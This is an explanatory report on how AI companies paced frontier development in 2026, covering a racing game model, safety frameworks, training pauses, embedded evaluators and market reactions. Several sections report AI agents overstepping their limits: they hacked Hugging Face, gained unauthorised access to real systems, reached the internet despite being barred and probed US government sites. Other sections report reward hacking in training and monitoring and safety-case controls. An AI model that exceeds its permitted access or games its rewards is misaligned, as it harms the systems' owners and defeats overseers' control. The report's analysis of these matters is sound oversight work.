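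The delay to Muse shows that Meta will hold back one of its own products to fix it, but not that it would let a rival stay ahead for a year.

Huang made a similar case at a conference on the same day. He said that a company should pause if it notices a product isn't safe, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the supposed conflict between speed and safety "a false choice". For most products he would be right, because engineers can usually find and fix a fault before it does much damage. But his rule only helps if the company notices the fault, and Amodei worries that AI systems are improving faster than people's ability to find their faults.

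At the same event, Amodei argued that society would lose little if AI development slowed down. He said companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value AI could already provide, so they could gain more from it even if it stopped improving. That may be true for customers, but a developer that slows down alone could still lose them to a rival.

In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks pointed out that the companies that had called for a slowdown are themselves the frontier, so nobody is stopping them from slowing down. If they don't want superintelligence to exist, he wrote, they can simply promise one another not to create it. He objected to two things they wanted in return. One was an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Sacks thought they wanted this exemption "so you can form a cartel". The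 other was a government approval process that would replace product liability.

Sacks is right to be suspicious of a chief executive who promises to slow down once everyone else does, because that executive may never have to do it. But he told the companies to agree with each other while opposing the legal protection that Amodei says some agreements would need. Sacks thinks this need is a pretence. Even if he is wrong about the law, either company could slow down by itself, so it matters whether a company that believes its own warnings would have a reason to do so.

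### Why a company might wait for its rivals

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pace their work or race. They share 12 units of profit, 6 each if they make the same choice. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Racing also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both companies, and the expected loss reduces their profits.

The table uses invented numbers to show A's results for two levels of danger, and B's results mirror A's. When the danger is lower, each company that races adds 2 to the expected loss. When it is higher, the first company to race adds 5 and the second adds only 1, because one reckless company is enough to create most of the danger.

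| Choices | A's profit | Loss, lower danger | A's total | Loss, higher danger | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A races, B paces | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| A paces, B races | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | −3 |
| Both race | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

Under the lower danger, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B paces, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 6 if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A's promise to pace if B does is not credible here, because A would gain 2 by breaking it.

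Under the higher danger, the promise is credible. If B paces, A gets 6 by pacing and only 5 by racing, so A wants to keep its word. But if B races, A still does better by racing too. A therefore needs to be confident about B. If *p* is the probability that B paces, A should pace when

6*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 5*p* + 0(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.75

A company could sincerely want to slow down and still race because it was only 60% sure that its rival would slow down too. If embedded evaluators could verify that the rival was doing so, the company's confidence might rise above 75%, enough for it to slow down, without either company changing its mind about the danger.

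Under the lower danger, verification works only if someone also punishes cheating. A gains 2 by breaking the agreement, so the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught must be more than 2. The fine must therefore be above 4 if evaluators catch half of all breaches, and above 20 if they catch one in ten.

Governments can't easily tell how dangerous a chief executive really thinks AI is, so they have good reason to want both evaluators and penalties. Together, these can work whether or not the executive is sincere.

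In the model, Sacks is right if the second company to race adds 5 to the danger, as the first does. A should then pace whatever B does, because even if B races, A gets −3 by pacing and −4 by racing. So an executive who expects a catastrophe, but will slow down only if others do, must think that their own company adds fairly little to the danger once its rivals are racing. That may be true of a company in third place, but it is much harder to believe of the company in front, because its progress pushes the others to go faster.

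Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which usually makes cheating less attractive. If A cheats this year, B can go back to racing next year, and A loses more than it gained. But recursive self-improvement might let A turn one year's advantage into a permanent lead, and then B's retaliation would come too late. So evaluators would have to discover a breach within weeks or months, which they could hardly do if they saw only finished models. Agreement is harder still with more than two companies, and some of the important ones are in China.

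### Are the warnings marketing, or a bid to shut out rivals?

Critics accuse AI executives of two kinds of self-interest. One is marketing, since warning that a product might end civilisation makes it sound powerful. The other is regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect established companies from competition.

If the warnings were marketing, executives would probably give them mostly when they had something to sell, and would avoid making their own company look dangerous. The timing of Amodei's September essay fits the first expectation. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking about a potential market of $30 trillion. Quartz remarked that an earlier warning from Amodei, in January 2026, came "from a podium built out of venture capital".

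Marketing may explain part of the tone of these warnings, since a company that sells itself as trustworthy gains something from candour, but it is a poor explanation for the warnings as a whole. Altman was warning about superhuman AI before OpenAI existed, and much of what Amodei says would make poor advertising. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's January essay in which he names AI companies as a source of risk, partly because they could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. He admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to say. In September he acknowledged that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic. Few companies advertise by telling customers that the product might attack strangers and that the government should be able to take it off the market.

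Regulatory capture is harder to rule out. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. If he were right, the companies would probably ask for protection from lawsuits and for rules that burden small developers. The leading companies would probably also support a slowdown, while those behind them would oppose it.

The companies' proposals mostly fail the first two tests. Lehane wants the rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and to leave start-ups alone. He also says the rules should not become a way to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amodei's testing requirement applies only above a threshold of computing power. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that obeying a new AI law should not protect companies from liability,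 and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does. A company that wanted protection would ask for the opposite on both points. This also answers one of Sacks's complaints, at least for Anthropic.

Other evidence favors the critics. Small developers lose their exemption as they grow, so a newcomer would start paying for tests and audits just as it became a serious competitor. A slowdown also tends to keep the leading companies ahead, and Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic wants to stop China from buying the most advanced chips, which would hold back some of its rivals, although the policy also has national security reasons behind it. The companies' positions also roughly match the strength of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have some of the strongest,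 want coordination, while Meta does not. Musk is an exception, but Anthropic is one of his customers.

Lehane replies that frontier laboratories already hold the power that critics fear, because they largely set their own rules. Public standards and independent checks would take some of that power away. This is a good answer as long as public officials write the standards themselves rather than adopting whatever the largest companies suggest.

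A leading company that feared catastrophe would say many of the same things as one that merely wanted to stay ahead, so public statements can't show which motive matters more. Actions would be more informative, such as supporting a limit that made the company lose its lead, or giving evaluators the right to publish bad news without its permission.

The companies' motives also matter less than the critics suggest. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects to letting the industry police itself, and his objection would be just as strong if every executive were sincere.

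### The positions of 30 November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both published new proposals on 30 November. Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The first three expand on what he asked for in June and September. The speed limit is the biggest addition because it would restrict how companies use AI in their own research, before there is any product to test.

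Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he expects that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts the risks can be made that small without really arguing for it. Much of Amodei's position depends on that claim, since extra time will reduce the danger only if researchers can use it to solve the problem.

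In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin describes two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

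Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. In 2023 they had stressed how risky and difficult it would be to stop the development of superintelligence. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and gave this as a reason for rules that bind everyone.

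OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. If the words that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

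Companies can calculate perplexity with little compute, and it is harder to argue about than a judgement of how intelligent a model seems. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". But the scores would be comparable only if companies tested their models on the same text and kept that text out of training. Perplexity is also a poor guide to what a model will do. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one had been trained further to plan attacks on computer networks. It also doesn't directly show how a model compares with people, who are much worse than language models at guessing the next word but still better at some other tasks.

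Altman and Brockman suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is closer to the real danger than a perplexity score, but someone would have to work out which score corresponds to losing that ability. According to Constantin, their post does not say where the first threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to those that did not.

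## Safety policies, training delays and withheld releases

Frontier companies' safety frameworks already contain capability thresholds like those OpenAI now proposes for everyone. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice paused advanced training for safety reasons, and Anthropic paused some training and later postponed its next model. Most of these slowdowns began after AI agents did something nobody had asked them to do, and a threshold played a part in only one.

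### From a test result to a decision

A safety framework is a set of if-then promises. The company names a kind of harm, such as cyberattacks, and defines how capable a model must be to make that harm much worse. It tests its models against this threshold, and if a model reaches it, the company must put certain safeguards in place before releasing the model, using it internally or training it further.

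The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes existing kinds of severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could bring about a new kind of harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new forms of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI promised that if a model reached the Critical threshold, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

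In August 2026 it had to apply the cyber threshold to an unreleased model called Astra:

1. **Test.** OpenAI ran its own evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities.
2. **Threshold.** A test can show that a model has an ability, but a failed test doesn't show that it lacks one, since better instructions or tools might bring the ability out. OpenAI therefore treated Astra as a model that might have crossed the line.
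3. **Safeguards.** OpenAI required its strictest isolation for all work involving Astra, and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. **Decision.** An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

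Training slowed but did not stop completely. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that some Astra training already met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says the framework committed OpenAI to a pause, whereas Axios describes a duty to slow down. The framework allows both readings because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that it considers adequate.

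Astra was on the market by 11 September, five weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Either the company's engineers worked very fast or the standard for release was fairly low. An outsider would have to examine the safeguards as well as the model to tell which.

The monitoring will continue to use computing power after the pauses end. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much as the work it monitors. If both draw on a fixed supply, monitoring uses 20 of every 120 units, so the company gets about 17% less of that work done.

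### What the revisions tightened and loosened

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their safety policies since the start of 2025, and all three policies now allow the company to do less on safety if its rivals do less.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, February 2026 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 |
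| Main method | Regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals | High and Critical thresholds | "Critical capability levels", each with its own security and safety measures |
| Promise to hold back | Delay development if needed, while it has a significant lead | Halt a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards | Release a model at a critical level only once an internal body accepts the safety argument |
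| If rivals are less careful | The promise to delay lapses when the lead does | May lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

These conditions reflect the same reasoning as that of a company that will slow down only if its competitors do. Stating them is more honest than making a promise the company would break under pressure. But if each company may relax its policy when another does, one careless release could lead all three to do so.

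The 2025 revisions loosened some safety commitments and strengthened others. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and added a clause allowing it to relax its safeguards in response to rivals, though it promised to announce any such change publicly and to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Days earlier, it had narrowed the range of insiders its security had to withstand.

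Anthropic made the biggest change in 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped a 2023 pledge to pause training if it could not meet its own safety standards in time. *The Voluntary Brake*, an essay on the change, describes the company's reasoning that a cautious company that stops can take itself out of the frontier "without removing the frontier from the world". The essay accepts that this is a real problem, but concludes that a pause controlled only by the company becomes negotiable once the policy takes competition into account, so final authority has to lie with someone who doesn't profit from continuing.

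The new policy gives outsiders more information in return. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that this level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Such reports make it easier to criticise the company, but a higher risk estimate doesn't automatically stop anything.

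OpenAI strengthened its controls in June 2026, when its models were approaching the top threshold for biology, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*. Two months later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company would rewrite its whole safety framework. OpenAI wants the new version to cover training as well as release. That would fill a gap, because the incidents of 2026 mostly happened while companies were training or testing models, and OpenAI concedes that its monitoring had not covered all such work. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers loss of control, the reporting of serious safety incidents and the procedure for changing that framework.

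Companies' promises were a poor guide to their actions. OpenAI continued some Astra training even though its promise to halt was still in force. Anthropic postponed its next model nine months after giving up its general pledge.

### Models held back from the public

Companies were withholding models long before they paused training. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote fairly convincing text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for spam and fake news. It published larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI lost little revenue from the delay because it was not yet selling access to its models. In July 2025 it postponed the release of its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 to run more safety tests, then released the model less than four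 weeks later.

Anthropic now holds back some versions of a model instead of the whole model, which costs it less. It launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, then withdrew both for a time at the US government's demand. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the two share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use. Mythos has fewer, and only a small group of partners may use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too great a cyber risk for the public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 in the same way in September.

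This arrangement deals with misuse, as long as the safeguards hold. It does little about loss of control, because the company can still use the unrestricted model. Axios reports that Anthropic's staff rely heavily on Mythos 5 and on an unreleased system, Model 2, for coding and other work. Anthropic says Model 2 is one of many experimental versions that it never meant to release, so it doesn't count as a model withheld for safety. But it shows that a company may never release its most useful research tools, and that it can delay releases without slowing its research.

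### OpenAI's two pauses

The main interruptions to training in 2026 differed a good deal in what they covered:

| Company and period | What stopped | Length | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face incident; Astra's cyber abilities | Smaller-scale training and testing |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning; some cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the training | Unauthorised actions by its models | Other training |
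| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | An agent's unexpected internet access | Work on less capable models |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Precaution | Smaller-scale research |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that comes after pretraining. The model tries tasks and receives a reward when it does well. Companies use this to turn a system that predicts text into an agent that can carry out long tasks. It can also teach a model to get the reward in ways its developers did not intend, a problem called reward hacking.

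Immediately after its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted these tasks one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its monitoring, but the largest such run it had planned was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI did not list pretraining among the activities it had stopped.

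OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune reports. That is hard to reconcile with the timing, since the first pauses came straight after the breach. The finding about Astra better explains the stricter rules that followed on 7 August. Fortune adds that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped one training run after an agent reached the public internet, which it was not supposed to be able to access, on 20 September. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). The company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training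 of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In its report, OpenAI attributes the pause to the September incident, but embarrassment over the government sites may have made a wide pause easier to justify.

OpenAI's explanation of the September pause shows a better way to decide when to stop than a capability threshold. Developers sometimes write a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough if certain assumptions hold. In its safety case, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Once the first assumption proved false, the safety case no longer supported continuing, regardless of the model's capabilities.

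OpenAI ended its pause after 11 days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company restarted reinforcement learning and internal use after tightening its controls and barring internet access during frontier training. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

### Anthropic's earlier interruptions

Anthropic had been interrupting its own work since early 2026, mostly out of public view. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 31 August, describes these interruptions. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks in which models practise) for about a month. Staff found faults in over 10% of the environments then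 in use and returned those to use only after repairing them.

Also in April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. These measures probably slowed new features more than new models. The February and April decisions look like ordinary quality control, which a company would want even if it cared only about selling a reliable product, but they are still evidence that it will slow down somewhat when it finds a fault.

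At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar incident. Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, though some environments remained closed until staff could review them or install better monitoring.

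Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause, which had probably begun before it made that statement. Other pauses may also be undisclosed, so ranking companies by their known pauses could be misleading.

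### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. The company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was not due to any incident. He calls it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

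Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes Amodei's footnote that this research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. A team can test ideas on small models in December and use the best ones in January, so the delayed model may start from a better design.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether Anthropic's pause was real. The company might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to use its chips for their later training, which would have left a gap in pretraining anyway. Others replied that Anthropic was also making disruptive changes to its staffing, and that an insider might expose a fake pause. The staffing argument is stronger, because a company that was merely between models would have little reason to move its model builders to other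 work indefinitely.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that in recent months Anthropic had reassigned dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Unlike the product engineers who moved in April, these people build frontier models, and they have no set date to return. Some of their new work will also help Anthropic's products, because models trained on cleaner data and better tasks are usually better. Anthropic therefore gives up less by moving them than the headcount suggests, though this doesn't make the move insincere.

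Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. This hold is separate from the pretraining delay, although some headlines confused the two. The hold is likely to cost revenue sooner because it affects models that Anthropic might otherwise sell now, while the delay affects a model that doesn't exist yet. A hold on general release need not stop the company from using a model itself or sharing it with selected partners, as it did with Mythos.

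### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic's third measure is aimed at recursive self-improvement. After training any model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

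Researchers would use the time to study the new model before it can influence its successor. For example, they would want to find out whether the model has learned to deceive its developers before it helps write the next model's training code.

The wait matters more as AI research speeds up. Suppose that a company needs *T* days to build a new model with the help of the last one, and must first wait *w* days. Each generation then takes *T* + *w* days, so the wait lengthens the cycle by *w* ÷ *T*:

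| Days to build the next model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | +8% | +33% | +50% |
| 30 | +47% | +200% | +300% |
| 5 | +280% | +1,200% | +1,800% |

A 14-day wait makes very little difference at a pace of about two models a year. If AI systems could build their successors in five days, the same wait would nearly quadruple the length of each cycle. However fast research becomes, the wait also limits development to 26 generations a year in which each model helps to build the next. A 90-day wait would limit it to about four.

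These percentages are upper limits, because people and older models can keep working during the wait. Much also depends on who decides whether a model "advances the frontier". A company could train a series of slightly better models, each seeming too small a step to trigger a wait, and end up just as far ahead. To prevent this, a law would have to measure progress from the last model that went through a full waiting period.

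Fourteen days is also short compared with the time companies have needed to find their own mistakes. Anthropic spent about a month on the April review of its training environments and has said it still missed some faulty ones. A two-week trial can show whether researchers are able to work under such a rule, but they would probably need longer to find a well-hidden flaw.

### Incident, precaution or shortage

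The summer and September pauses were responses to incidents, while Anthropic presented the November delay as a precaution. The delay was roughly what a commentator who writes as Roon had asked for after the summer pauses: "Next time let's do it proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

A delay described as a "precaution" can still have several motives. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and on 19 November more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, where Jacob Coxon spoke. There were also rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which it has not confirmed and some experts doubt. If Amodei is right that no incident caused the delay, it is the best candidate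 so far for a slowdown that warnings helped cause. But the company could equally have made the decision because of its own research, which had been revealing faults since February.

Companies also delay models for reasons unrelated to safety. Meta put off the largest version of Llama 4 in 2025 because its engineers struggled to improve it enough. In September 2026, around the time Altman was discussing a voluntary safety pause with his staff, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra had used up so much computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company short of chips might be tempted to describe a delay caused by the shortage as a safety pause.

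One way to tell whether a delay is about safety is to look at what would end it. A delay caused by a chip shortage ends when more chips arrive, and one caused by a disappointing model ends when the model improves. A safety pause should end when a particular safeguard works. OpenAI's September pause fits this description quite well, because the company said it would confirm that it had fixed the weakness and then have people attack the system to find others. Anthropic's condition for January was that it be satisfied with its progress, which leaves much more to its own judgement.

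Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing, and a company that pauses without adding such controls only gains time.

### Embedded evaluators

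The main argument for embedded evaluators is that outsiders cannot verify a pause from a company's blog posts. Evaluators with an employee's access can attend meetings, read internal records, ask staff about their worries and see which training runs are under way. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed only that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. A White House accord has recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry.

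When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company shared unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and let the reviewers interview key employees. Most testers get far less access. But the company chose the documents, and a company that wanted to mislead reviewers could leave out important ones, which an evaluator with a staff login could look for directly.

METR returned to Anthropic in autumn 2026 to examine internal data and interview staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The finding is awkward for a company that was calling for a slowdown, and its publication is a good sign for METR's independence.

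OpenAI also brought in outsiders after the Hugging Face breach. One of them, Redwood Research, concluded that the agents had been trying to get a high score and were not pursuing a longer-term scheme. Such investigations help explain an incident, but they start after the damage is done. Embedded evaluators might notice weak controls before an incident occurs.

An evaluator's independence depends on access, but also on who chooses and pays them, whether they can publish without permission, and whether the company can remove them. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it easier to stop working with a company that restricts its work. Embedded evaluators also create a security risk, because each is another person from whom someone might steal secrets. METR disclosed two notable security incidents of its own in 2026, though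 it believes nobody reached sensitive information in either.

AI companies can currently withdraw any access they give evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release, but did not get Mythos 5.1 in advance. Anthropic had not publicly explained why, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the institute did test Astra before its release. Evaluators whose future access depends on a company's goodwill have a reason to soften their criticism.

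Anthropic's pretraining delay would be a good early test of the arrangement. Embedded evaluators could check whether the company had really scheduled a run for November and how it used its chips instead, then publish their findings.

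## How investors, customers and insurers react

Investors have reacted to the prospect of slower AI development more than to the danger. Chipmakers' shares fell on the first trading day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. In November, Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced a training delay. Other news moved prices on both days, so what Amodei said can explain only part of either change.

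### How a warning can move money

A share is worth roughly what investors expect the company to earn in future, with later earnings counting for less. A warning can lower the share's value if investors come to expect laws that restrict the company, lawsuits over harm its systems cause, or product delays because it has decided to slow down. A warning can also raise the share's value. If AI agents might soon take over the internet, that implies the technology is very capable, and it could make a lot of money before anything goes wrong. Nature's 2023 editorial similarly argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment in technology firms.

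These effects can hide one another. Suppose a law would cut a company's profits by 20%, and a warning raises the chance of that law passing from 10% to 30%. Expected profits fall by about 4%. If the same warning persuades investors that the technology is worth 5% more, the share price rises by about 1%, and nobody could tell from the price that investors had become more worried about regulation.

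Share prices are even weaker evidence of how likely investors think extinction is. Investors have little reason to sell because of that risk, since having sold would not help them if everyone died. Interest rates might be more informative, because people who expected to die within ten years would save less and borrow more, which would push rates up. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5% on 14 September 2026, for the first time in nearly three years, but Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, links the rise to inflation, government debt and the price of oil, which are enough to explain it.

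### The September call for a slowdown

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, so American investors could first react on Monday. That day the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 0.5%, and Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train most AI models, fell 3.4%. To estimate how much of such a fall is due to a particular event, economists use an event study, which in its simplest form subtracts the market's movement from the company's:

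abnormal return = company's return − market's return

For Nvidia: −3.4% − (−0.5%) = −2.9 percentage points

A fuller version accounts for some shares swinging more than the market. If Nvidia usually moved twice as far as the index (an invented figure), the market's fall would account for one point of its loss, leaving −2.4. Researchers estimate this multiple, called beta, from months of earlier prices. They also use those prices to estimate how large abnormal returns usually are. If Nvidia's abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 2 points, for example, a move of at least 2.9 points would happen about one day in seven. Nvidia's fall is therefore weak evidence by itself.

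The pattern across companies is more convincing. The chipmaker AMD fell 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk fell about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Several software companies had lost value earlier because investors feared competition from AI. Choe reports that on 14 September Autodesk rose 7.8%, Intuit 5.5% and Adobe 5.3%. A slower AI race would hurt chipmakers and help software companies. Oil prices were also rising that morning and investors expected higher interest rates, but neither is a good reason to sell one group and buy the other.

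SoftBank, a Japanese group with a big stake in OpenAI, saw the largest fall, with its shares losing 10.7% in Tokyo. Sam Altman had just supported the idea of a slowdown, but he had also said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public. That delay would have disappointed SoftBank's shareholders even if nobody had mentioned safety.

By mid-morning, some of the biggest spenders on AI had gained, with Alphabet up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while an index of chip companies was down almost 6%. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) gives an explanation from Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson. The large cloud companies have to keep building data centres as long as AI keeps improving quickly. If progress slows, they can stop building and still collect income from the data centres they have, so their cash flow rises while Nvidia loses orders.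 Amazon's cash flow surged in the same way when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic.

Luria doubted that a slowdown was happening, because the laboratories had not announced a moratorium on training. Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected Meta and other developers to use any pause by OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. He also pointed out that China was not slowing down. Z.AI, one of its leading AI companies, raised $5 billion that weekend.

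A fall in Nvidia's share price does not slow AI development directly, since Nvidia can make as many chips as before. Development would slow if cloud companies cut their capital spending (what they pay for lasting assets such as data centres) or if AI companies could no longer raise money. The investors who sold Nvidia shares were betting that cloud companies would cut this spending.

The market fell another 0.5% on 15 September, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) links to expectations of higher interest rates. Event studies often add up several days' abnormal returns in case investors react slowly. Here a longer window would have mixed reactions to the call for a slowdown with reactions to news about the Federal Reserve.

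### The November training delay

On Monday 30 November Amodei announced the six-week pretraining delay and his proposals for new laws. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9%, and most other AI companies gained too, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). The table compares the first trading day after each of Amodei's announcements, subtracting the S&P 500's change before rounding.

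| | 14 September | Less the S&P 500 | 30 November | Less the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | – | +0.6% | – |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −2.9 points | +1.4% | +0.7 points |
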